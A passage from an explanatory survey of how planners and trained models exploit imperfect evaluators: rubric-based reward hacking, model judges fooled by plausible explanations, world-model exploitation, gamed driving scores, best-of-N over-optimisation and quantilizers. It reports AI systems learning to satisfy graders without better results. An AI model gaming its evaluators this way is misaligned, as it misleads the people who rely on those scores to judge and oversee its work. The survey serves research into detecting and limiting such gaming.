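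A loop can produce the same effect without training. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and picked the one the judge rated highest. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the judge's overstatement from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

A written justification can also mislead a judge, and most plans come with one. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models and found that adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rejection rate by about 13 points on average. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became stricter.

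Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, so a wrong answer passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. On 128 problems, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers with this method, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer and reject the proposed one if unsure.

This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems when allowed to reason. On the coding problems, the remedy reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 38 points to 23 but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse. The remedy also requires an answer that can be matched, and two good plans for the same goal may have little in common. Zhou suggests that a judge of open-ended work could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but hasn't tried it.

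Giving the judge a trusted reference has a similar limit, because the judge can then reject correct answers that differ from the reference. In *JuryProbe* (2026), panels of three judges unanimously accepted 10 of 190 false claims without references and none with them. A reference settles whether a factual claim is true, but several different summaries of an article can all be correct. When *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gave a judge a human-written summary alongside the original article, the share of correct sentences that the judge called errors rose from 31% to 70%. A judge given one good plan as a reference might reject other good plans in the same way.

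### Training a planner with hidden rubrics

The best evidence that a model judge can improve plans comes from Goel and colleagues, who gave the judge more information than the planner. They took this information from several thousand machine-learning papers, since a published paper records both the researchers' goal and what they learned in reaching it. One language model extracted a research goal, a list of requirements for a good plan and a reference solution from each paper. A second model cut each list to the best ten items.

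The planner, Qwen-3-30B, wrote eight plans from the goal alone. A frozen copy of the same model graded them using the rubric and the reference solution. For each rubric item, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan and listed any breaches of seven general guidelines, such as vagueness, overlooked flaws or needless expense. The plan's score was the share of rubric items with no breaches. Training then raised the probability of plans that scored above the average of the eight.

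This loop changes the model's weights rather than revising individual plans. After training, the planner writes each plan in one attempt, without seeing a rubric.

Hidden rubrics help because checking for a feature is easier than thinking of it. For example, one goal was to design a system that rewrites the instructions for software tools so that language models can use them better. The rubric required a rule for when to stop rewriting, which the goal didn't mention. A grader can check whether a plan includes such a rule even if it would never have proposed one itself. In tests with a smaller planner, training raised the share of rubric items satisfied from 12.0% to 29.7%, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4. Without the goal-specific rubrics the share reached 20.9%, and without the general guidelines it reached 19.8%.

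The rubrics were only partly hidden, because a planner could infer some items from the goal alone. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model check for such items, and it flagged 31% of the items in the machine-learning set. A planner can earn some credit for these by paraphrasing the goal, although a plan should respect the constraints it was given. Wang and colleagues reduced the figure to 3.7% in their own data by drawing the question from a paper's aims and background and the reference answer from its methods and experiments.

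In early runs, the plans grew much longer. A longer plan is more likely to mention each rubric item, and model judges also tend to score longer text higher. Goel and colleagues therefore limited the final plan to 750 words but did not limit the reasoning before it. A plan that exceeded the limit lost one point, enough to cancel a perfect score.

They then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 new goals. Each goal went to three experts, who each spent 45 minutes on it, for a total of 225 hours.

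| Question | Experts who chose the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements better | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better results | 73.4% |
| More thorough and robust experiments | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is good evidence, because people made the comparisons and Goel and colleagues ran the study only once, after finishing the method. The average rating rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The last two rows show that the trained planner's plans looked more rigorous but would be harder to carry out.

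The evidence outside machine learning is weaker, because only language models judged those plans. Rubric scores rose for medical goals and for recent preprints in other fields. But three frontier models disagreed when comparing whole plans. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the trained model's plan 56% to 69% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 29%.

Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. Training for longer would have made the plans worse in some respects. The grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps the scores from Claude Sonnet 4, which played no part in the reward, stopped keeping up. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. Later plans contained unnecessary details that may have inflated the grader's scores. On cost and effort, the grader's scores rose while Claude's fell, which agrees with the experts' views on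 feasibility.

Choosing to stop training at step 100 required a second judge, Claude, which agreed with the majority of experts on which plan was better only 50% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5. The experts' verdict shows that training had helped by step 100, but not that this was the best place to stop.

### Better rubric scores, worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show that rubric-based training can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something important. They trained models to answer medical and science questions and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three frontier models.

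With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the first failure grew during training. Among the medical rubric items that the judge had newly credited, the share that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part requirement, only implied the required point or mentioned a related topic.

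The stronger judge didn't prevent the second failure. When the frontier models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much longer and less accurate.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. People can list what a good answer or plan should include much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. The word limit and the guidelines about flaws and expense probably reduced the effect of this imbalance on Goel's planner, but its plans still became less feasible.

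A second judge can reveal both failures while a loop is running. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family, and it treats a widening gap between their scores as a sign of gaming. But if both judges use the same rubric, they can both miss whatever it omits.

### From approval to results

Rubrics work best for checking necessary conditions. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), AI agents wrote papers on open research problems, and graders assessed them using rubrics prepared before the experts saw the papers. The rubric verdicts matched all 41 expert judgments about whether a paper had followed the requested direction. They missed many of the experts' criticisms of scientific merit, such as a paper's failure to lead its reader through the findings, and they missed the most criticisms on the papers that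 experts criticised most.

Expert judgment of a plan is also only a proxy for its outcome. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Other researchers scored the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterwards. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure.

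According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the overall score fell after the experiments by 1.98 points for the model's ideas and by 0.63 for the experts'. Before the experiments, reviewers had to guess how effective the ideas would be, and they rated the model's ideas higher, at 6.00 to the experts' 4.83. Afterward the model's ideas scored 4.13 to the experts' 4.78, a difference small enough to be chance.

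Goel and colleagues didn't carry out any of their plans either. The 73.4% who expected better results from the trained planner were also making a forecast, and the model they favored had learned to write plans that satisfy a reader.

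## Planning against a simulator or a learned model of the world

Nobody can build an accurate simulator of medicine, but a computer can predict the movements of a robot or a car fairly well for a few seconds. A planner can therefore try out a plan before the machine moves. Engineers write some simulators by hand from the laws of physics. Where that is too difficult, they train a neural network, called a *world model*, on recordings of the machine at work. From the current state s and an action a, the world model f predicts the next state:

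s′ = f(s, a)

A plan here is a sequence of actions. To score it, the planner applies f to the current state and the first action, then to the predicted state and the second action, and so on. Researchers call this a *rollout*. The score M(p) is the total reward for the predicted states. If the task is to reach a goal, planners often minimize the distance between the last predicted state and the goal instead. The outcome U(p) is the same quantity calculated from the states the machine actually passes through. Anyone who carries out the plan can therefore measure the proxy gap, which is the difference between M(p) and U(p).

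### Two ways to search

The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) improves a plan by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a few hundred action sequences from a normal distribution, with a separate mean and spread for each action.
2. Roll out every sequence in the world model and score it.
3. Keep the best-scoring tenth or so, the *elites*.
4. Replace the mean and spread of each action with those of the elites.

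If three elite plans turn the wheel by 9, 11 and 13 degrees, the next round draws angles around 11 with a standard deviation of 1.6. The search usually narrows this way with each round, and many planners return the last mean as the plan.

Gradient-based planning uses the fact that a neural network is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in each action would change the predicted result. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, describe the usual procedure:

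1. Start with random actions.
2. Roll them out and calculate the loss L, the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal.
3. Calculate the slope ∂L/∂a for each action a.
4. Replace each action with a − η ∂L/∂a, where η sets the step size, and go back to step 2.

Each revision needs one rollout, whereas a round of CEM needs hundreds. Both methods can stop at a local optimum. Both can also settle on a sequence whose outcome the model overestimates, which researchers call *model exploitation*. Model exploitation begins with the same selection effect as the optimiser's curse, but the search also moves later proposals towards the error.

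### A shortcut that exists only in the model

Suppose a warehouse cart has to reach a shelf behind a wall. It earns 20 points on arrival and loses one for each step it takes, up to a limit of ten steps. The real route goes through a door and takes all ten steps, so it scores 10 points. The world model learned from recordings that include few collisions with the wall, and it wrongly predicts that the cart can pass through the wall at one spot. In the model, the cart takes that route in four steps and scores 16 points. A real cart that tries it pushes against the wall for ten steps and scores −10.

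Let 1% of random plans go through the door and 0.1% through the false gap, while the rest go nowhere and score −10. A planner that picks the best of N random plans then gets these averages:

| Plans tried | Predicted points | Real points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −7.8 | −8.1 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 10.8 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | −2.6 |
| 10,000 | 16.0 | −10.0 |

A few hundred plans are enough to find the door but usually too few to find the gap. CEM can find the gap with fewer samples, because once a few plans that use it are among the elites, CEM draws more plans like them in the next round.

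Errors also compound with the length of the plan. Suppose each prediction adds an error of up to δ, and each further step multiplies the existing error by up to L. After H steps the error can reach

δ (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = δ (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

With δ = 1 cm and L = 1.2, the prediction error can reach 7 cm after five steps, 26 cm after ten and 187 cm after 20. A longer plan also has more actions to adjust and so more ways to reach a state that the model predicts badly.

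### Predicted and real results side by side

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran CEM in published world models and carried out the current plan in a simulator after every round. They drew 300 sequences in each round and kept 30. In one task, Wall, an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in the next room.

For 11 rounds, the predicted and real costs fell together, and the plan solved 56% of the 148 problems. After that, the predicted cost kept falling while the real cost rose. The plan solved 39% of the problems by round 30 and 28% by round 60. When Tian and colleagues carried out pairs of candidates from round 10, the real difference in cost was about 85% of the predicted difference. At round 20 it was 44%, so CEM was selecting mostly on model error.

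They traced the problem to faulty training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving one. The model therefore underestimated how far an action moves the agent's position, and CEM chose actions that were too large. After retraining on corrected positions, CEM solved 82% of the problems. The model had still passed its ordinary validation test because the test data had the same fault.

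The damage varies greatly between tasks. CEM's final plan failed on 52% of the Wall problems that CEM had solved at some round. Seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of their solved problems, and the other six lost at most 8%.

This variation explains an apparent conflict with Agrawal and colleagues, who measured the gap between the real and predicted loss,

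Δ = L_real − L_model

On a maze task, Δ grew steadily under gradient-based planning but stayed near zero under CEM, so they described CEM as more robust to model error. Tian and colleagues also found that CEM lost no solved problems on that maze. CEM did not do as well on Wall.

### Penalties for plans the model may have wrong

One remedy is to train several models and penalise plans on which they disagree. With K models that give plan p the scores M₁(p), …, M_K(p), the planner can maximise

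mean of the M_k(p) − λ × standard deviation of the M_k(p)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one of five models has the false gap in the wall and four don't. The shortcut's scores are then 16 and four times −10, with a mean of −4.8 and a standard deviation of 10.4. With λ = 1 the shortcut gets −15.2, and the door, on which all five agree, keeps its 10. If all five models have learned the same gap, there is no penalty. On Wall, penalising disagreement among five predictors raised CEM's success from 39% to 61%, well short of what correcting the data achieved. Models that learn from the same faulty recordings are likely to share some of their errors.

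A second remedy is to stay close to what the machine has done before. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, replaced the predicted return G with

G + α Σ log p(x)

where each x is a short stretch of the plan's states and actions, p(x) is its probability in past experience, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Estimating p(x) directly is hard, so they trained a network g to remove artificial noise from recorded stretches. It changes familiar stretches little and unfamiliar ones a lot, so the planner can subtract α‖g(x) − x‖² for each stretch.

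One test used a simulated chemical reactor that had to raise its output without exceeding a pressure limit. The plan made without the penalty stayed within the limit in the learned model but exceeded it in the simulator. The penalised plan reached the new output in about ten hours, much faster than engineer-designed controllers did. On a simulated two-legged runner, the penalty raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967, though results varied by about 3,000 either way. Gradient-based planning failed completely without the penalty and averaged 12,796 with it.

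The penalty also discourages exploration. When Boney and colleagues trained agents from scratch with it, the agents learned quickly for about ten episodes and then plateaued below the level that an unpenalised ensemble method eventually reached.

Familiarity is a poor guide when an exploited model predicts a familiar-looking future. On Wall, the failed plans' predicted final states lay as close to the training data as real ones in all cases but one. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a small network g to work backwards from two successive predicted states, z and z′, to the action that should connect them. Their world models predict one state for every block of five actions, and two states reveal only the block's total, s(a). The penalty on a plan is the average over its blocks of

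‖g(z, z′) − s(a)‖²

This raised CEM's success on Wall from 39% to 76% without any correction to the data. On the maze that CEM already solved every time, it lowered success to 92%. They recommend it only for planners that lose many problems they had solved in earlier rounds. People can check this by running the plan from each round on about 50 test problems.

Another approach improves the model itself. Agrawal and colleagues nudged recorded states and actions in the direction that most increased the model's prediction error, then trained on the altered examples:

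minimise over θ: the average of max over δ, ε of ‖f_θ(z + δ, a + ε) − z′‖²

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and δ and ε are small changes. Gradient-based planning then solved 98% of the maze problems, up from 68%, and 96% of the Wall problems, up from 80%. A more obvious method, training the model on what really happened when the simulator ran the planner's own plans, left success on Wall at 80%. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle for gradient-based planning is an uneven loss surface with many poor local minima, and that more data alone won't remove it. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) avoids part of the problem by blocking gradients that pass through predicted states.

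The oldest remedy is to replan. In *model-predictive control*, the planner optimises H actions, carries out the first one or the first few, observes the real state, and plans again from there. This gives prediction errors less time to build up between observations. But each new search usually starts from the previous solution, so the total amount of optimisation grows, and Boney and colleagues found that this made exploitation worse.

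### Matching human drivers and driving well

Automated driving has the largest body of evidence on simulated scores. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of scoring a planner on nuPlan, a benchmark containing 1,300 hours of recorded driving.

The *open-loop* score measures how closely the planned path for the next eight seconds matches the human driver's in position and heading. The simulator replays the recording whatever the planner proposes, so the planner's mistakes never affect what happens next. For the *closed-loop* score, the planner controls the car for 15 seconds. This score combines progress, safe distances, speed and comfort, and usually drops to zero after an at-fault collision. Other traffic follows the recording or reacts by a simple rule.

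| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

IDM is a rule, more than 20 years old, that keeps the car in the centre of its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. PDM-Open is a small network that predicts the human driver's path from the lane and the car's recent motion. In one scene, IDM drove safely but got a low open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human driver. PDM-Open chose the same lane as the human, but its small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

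PDM-Closed simulates 15 candidate paths and follows the one that scores highest. Its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's, which probably helps explain its high closed-loop scores. PDM-Hybrid keeps the same path for the first two seconds and applies a learned correction after that. The car's controller uses only those two seconds, so the two planners drive identically, yet PDM-Hybrid's open-loop score is 84 and PDM-Closed's is 42.

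Dauner and colleagues also found that IDM drove better than every learned planner they tested. Since then, *CaRL* (2025), a planner trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator, has outperformed IDM, scoring 91.3 with recorded traffic and 90.6 with reacting traffic.

The simulated traffic affects the scores too. IDM controls the reacting cars, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan, acknowledges that this may favour IDM as a planner. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced this traffic with learned traffic that drives more like people, the recorded human path's score rose from 75.9 to 94.3 on one set of scenes, while IDM's score fell from 72.4 to 70.8.

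### Planners that optimise a driving score

Closed-loop simulation is slow, so many researchers now use NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates one four-second plan among recorded traffic. Its PDM score is

collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

with every term between 0 and 1. A plan that leaves the road gets zero. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. Distance from the human path had no significant relationship with closed-loop driving across seven systems. The PDM score ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as Bench2Drive did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. One very cautious system fell from third to fifth, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving more heavily.

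A high correlation among existing planners doesn't show that the score is safe to optimize. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) shifted planned paths into the wrong lane while keeping the other scored properties nearly the same. The cars drove an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic direction, but the average PDM score changed by only 0.00002. Reinforcement learning on this score raised the planner ReCogDrive-2B from 0.863 to 0.905, but its lane keeping fell from 0.860 to 0.802 and its compliance with traffic direction fell slightly. Another planner, NoRD, improved on nearly every measure but started from a much lower score.

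Zhu and colleagues then tested optimised planners in closed loop on 288 difficult scenes. In one version, a controller steered the car along each plan and smoothed out abrupt movements. In the other, the car moved exactly as planned.

| Change in score after optimisation | With controller | Exactly as planned |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
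| TOAD (search, no training) | +0.073 | +0.093 |

For two of these planners, the gain depended entirely on the controller. In an earlier run without the controller, 83% of the trained Qwen-Drive's plans included slowing down half a second ahead. But the planner replanned every half-second, and in 196 scenes every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment. Before training, this happened in one scene. A plan can therefore include sensible braking that the car never carries out. Zhu and colleagues have not established how much this contributed to the lower scores.

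TOAD, which held up under both conditions, comes from Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*. It runs CEM on the acceleration and turning of a planned path, typically for five rounds of 64 samples with eight elites. A learned scorer S estimates driving quality, and the search maximises

S(u) − λ₁‖u − u₀‖² − λ₂ × discomfort

where u is the sequence of controls and u₀ is the planner's original proposal. This is again a penalty for leaving familiar ground. The choice of scorer mattered as well. Scorers that had learned to rank a fixed list of paths did well on that list, but searching with them produced worse driving scores than not searching.

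*DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that, across six planners, adding candidate paths raised the score of the best available path but lowered the score of the path picked by a single learned scorer. In one scene, moving a path's requested end point by five centimetres changed its true score from 100 to 0. The paper's method replaces the current path only if two scorers both predict a gain, and it ranks candidates by the smaller gain. It raised about half of the zero-scoring plans above zero but reduced some others to zero, so the share of zero scores fell from 1.63% to 1.13%.

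Closed-loop benchmarks also have faults. In *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues show that Bench2Drive's default controller often replaces a planner's steering with its own steering towards the next point on the route. On ten test routes, disabling this override cut the planner UniAD's score from 53 to 20 and left another planner, VAD, unchanged at 52. A program that ignored its cameras and drove towards each route point at constant speed scored 49. The benchmark's comfort score mostly measured time spent standing still, and the two had a correlation of 0.97 across eight planners.

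### What acting and observing adds

On Wall, tripling the number of candidates in each round of CEM raised success only from 39% to 45%, which could be chance. Replanning helped far more. In the benchmark's standard procedure, each search stops after ten rounds and the agent carries out the plan. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and the total rose to 88% when the agent observed where it had ended up and planned once more. The world model still underestimated movement by half, but the second search started from the agent's real position, and any remaining distance was usually short.

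This works only if the machine can try again after the first attempt, which a car may not be able to do after a collision. The new observation also has to change the next plan. The warehouse cart would push against the wall, observe that it hadn't moved, and choose the false gap again, because neither its position nor its model had changed. Boney and colleagues' agents avoided this by adding each episode to their data and retraining the model. One failed attempt gives the cart a recording of the collision that the training data lacked, whereas more rollouts in the old model would only repeat the prediction that the cart gets through.

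## Whether to maximise the score: early stopping, quantilizers and the case against plan-grading agents

The warehouse cart could correct its model by failing once and recording what happened. Many planners can't risk a failure, so they have to keep using a score they know is flawed. They can still choose how hard to maximise it. A planner can stop searching early, while the outcome is probably still improving, or pick at random from the high-scoring plans instead of always taking the top one. The alignment researcher Alex Turner goes further and argues that people should not build agents that aim to get high grades for their plans.

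### When to stop climbing

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues use geometry to explain why an outcome can rise and then fall as an agent pursues an imperfect score. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. The paper describes the agent's behaviour as a list of numbers, one for each combination of state and action. Each number is how often the agent takes that action in that state, with later times counting for less. The agent's average reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. The possible lists fill a many-dimensional shape with flat faces.

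The score and the true reward each increase fastest in some direction through this shape. If the two directions are less than 90° apart, an agent that starts inside the shape and moves straight in the score's direction also raises the true reward. Eventually it reaches a face and has to move along it in whichever direction raises the score fastest, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose a depot has ten spare hours a day to divide between careful loading and route planning. An hour of loading is really worth 3 points and an hour of planning 2, but the score counts loading as 2 and planning as 3. The depot starts with two hours of each and always makes the change that raises the score fastest.

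| | Loading | Planning | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| All ten hours in use | 4.4 | 5.6 | 25.6 | 24.4 |
| Highest score | 0 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

While the depot has spare hours, it adds time to both loading and planning, and the score and the true value both rise. Once the spare hours run out, it can raise the score only by moving hours from loading to planning. Each hour moved adds a point to the score and takes a point off the true value.

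The stopping rule comes from the same picture. Let θ be the largest angle that could separate the true reward from the score, and let φ be the angle between the agent's next move and the score's direction. The next move could then be as much as φ + θ away from the true reward's direction, and it can lower the true reward only if that sum is more than 90°. Nobody has to measure φ directly, because the score gained per unit of distance is ‖R‖ cos φ, where ‖R‖ is the gain from moving straight in the score's direction. The agent should therefore stop when

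score gained per unit of distance < ‖R‖ sin θ

In the depot, θ is 22.6°, so the threshold is 38% of the initial rate of gain. Once the spare hours run out, the rate drops to 20% of its initial value, so the rule stops the optimisation at a true value of 24.4. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rate never rises along the steepest path, so it can't recover later. They also prove that the stopping point has the best guaranteed true reward of any point on the path.

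The rule depends on a good estimate of θ. If the depot's managers believed θ was at most 10°, the rule would let them go on to the highest score, and they would lose 4.4 points of true value. But if the score were exactly right and they still allowed for an error of 22.6°, they would stop at a true value of 25.6 when they could have reached 30. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind a learned score, or from a sample of expert judgments.

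They tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, with randomly generated pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. Since about four in five experiments had no fall to prevent, this is a large loss to accept unless a fall would do serious damage.

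Applying the rule to written plans is harder. An engineer can count how often a simulated agent takes each action, but nobody has a way to describe a research plan as a list of numbers so that the score and the outcome are both weighted sums of those numbers. The rule does suggest a rough warning sign for a refinement loop. A revision that changes much of the plan for a tiny gain in score is more suspect than a small change with the same gain.

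### How many plans to compare

With best-of-N, the amount of selection is simply N. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show how the outcome depends on it. Put all the plans that a proposer might write in order of score, from position 0 for the lowest to position 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average outcome of the plans at position u. The average outcome of best-of-N is then

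V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

The weight N u^(N−1) concentrates near 1 as N grows. With 64 plans, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. A fault that affects only the top 0.1% hardly matters until N approaches 1,000, and it will usually go undetected in a trial with 100 plans. Good results at one value of N are therefore weak evidence that results will be good at a much larger N.

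Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can't change direction more often than Q does. If the outcome climbs with the score and then drops among the very highest scores, V(N) has at most one peak, and a planner can safely stop at the first decline. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state the stronger result that V(N) has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward. That can't be correct. Suppose Q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. The formula gives

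V(N) = N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 10) + N/(N + 100)

which rises to 0.55 at four plans, falls to 0.45 at 25, and reaches 0.92 at 1,000. A planner that stopped at the first decline would miss most of the possible gain. Real evaluators may rarely behave like this, but nobody can rule it out without measuring outcomes at larger values of N.

Gui and colleagues then examined published data on 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all involving programming exercises. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one combination. It peaked with two answers to choose from and had dropped 5.9 percentage points by 32. In three others, selecting by score lowered accuracy from the start, by 8 to 17 points.

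They used half of the questions to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limit improved accuracy by 9.2 points over always taking the best of 32. Over all 65, the average improvement was only 0.85 points, since most combinations needed no limit. So such a check is mainly useful for identifying the few evaluators that people shouldn't use for selection at all.

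HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method, calculates the N at which one more plan stops helping. Like the check by Gui and colleagues, it requires a sample of plans with known outcomes. Estimates from such a sample also contain errors, so picking the N with the highest estimated outcome brings back the optimiser's curse. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proposes a more cautious rule. For each N on a fixed list, the rule calculates a lower confidence limit on the improvement over taking a single plan. It then selects the N with the highest limit, or a single plan if no limit is above zero.

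A planner can also keep N large without always picking the highest-scoring plan. *Soft best-of-N* picks a plan with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, the choice is random, and when λ is very large, the method almost always picks the top-scoring plan. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers and made the true reward fall as the score rose among the top 5%. From about 50 samples upwards, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N.

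*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on a simulated robot arm. The robot's control model proposed N short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator scored each for safety and progress. The robot carried out five steps of the chosen sequence and then chose again. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the simulator, so that it misplaced objects by about 10 centimetres in each direction or made the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

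Increasing the number of proposals from one to 75 raised the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, averaged over 60 tasks and the three kinds of error. With an accurate simulator, the share rose to 49.8%. On one group of tasks, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75. That fall could be due to chance, since there were only 50 trials at each setting and this group was highlighted in the paper because it showed the effect.

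Better evidence comes from a test of a rule that considered only movements the simulator predicted to be safe. Khattar and colleagues applied the rule to the same saved situations with different numbers of proposals. It chose an unsafe movement 95 times with five proposals and 161 times with 75. The larger search found more dangerous movements that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe, and no filter based on the simulator's predictions could have removed them.

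Soft selection helped somewhat:

| Simulator error, 75 proposals | Safe completion: top score | Safe completion: soft | Violations: top score | Violations: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Misplaced objects | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The soft results use a different λ in each row, and the researchers picked each one because it looked best of the four they tried on the same tasks. Some of the improvement is therefore probably luck. Also, someone who didn't know which error the simulator had wouldn't know which λ to use.

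### Quantilizers

All these methods need some knowledge of how the evaluator goes wrong. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one that needs much less. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) uses the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash to introduce the problem. Taylor's alternative to such a maximiser is the *quantilizer*.

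A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a source of plans people already trust, such as those their own staff would write. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A simple version with q = 10% draws 1,000 plans, scores them, and picks one of the best 100 at random.

Let γ(p) be the probability of plan p under the base distribution. The quantilizer gives a plan the probability γ(p)/q if it is in the top fraction and zero if it isn't, so no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now let h(p) be the harm that plan p would do, which is zero or more. The quantilizer's average harm satisfies

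average harm ≤ Σ (γ(p)/q) h(p) = (1/q) × average harm under the base distribution

The proof doesn't use the score, so the guarantee holds however bad the score is. It also holds if nobody has specified the harm in advance or can detect it.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 from the base distribution is an exploit that gets the top score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is an exploit with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A 10% quantilizer picks an exploit with probability 0.001/0.1, or 1%. To compare outcomes as well, suppose the score is exact for all other plans, their outcomes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an exploit has an outcome of 0.

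| Method | Chance of picking an exploit | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One plan from the base | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| Best of 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 10% quantilizer | 1% | 1.74 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |

The quantilizer does best here even though the exploits are merely useless. If they were harmful, best-of-1,000 would look much worse.

Best-of-10 has the same guarantee as the 10% quantilizer. A plan can't win unless it is among the ten drawn, so its chance of winning is at most ten times its base probability. Best-of-N with a small N is therefore fairly cautious. The quantilizer gets a higher average score under the same limit because it gives the top plans as much probability as the limit allows.

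If exploits are very rare, however, the quantilizer's caution greatly lowers the average quality of the chosen plan. With one exploit per million plans, best-of-1,000 averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean and the 10% quantilizer about 1.75. The quantilizer is then the better choice only if an exploit does harm equivalent to at least about 1,500 standard deviations of ordinary outcomes. Lowering q to 1% raises its average to about 2.67 but allows ten times as much harm. Harder selection has diminishing returns even with a perfect score. In a model with normally distributed outcomes, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that no way of choosing among N plans can average more than √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. The limit on harm for best-of-N grows in proportion to N.

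Critics have objected that quantilizers select too weakly to be useful. Choosing from the top tenth adds only about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10) to the skill already in the base distribution. This weakness is serious if the base plans are random sequences of actions, but much less so if they come from a skilled team.

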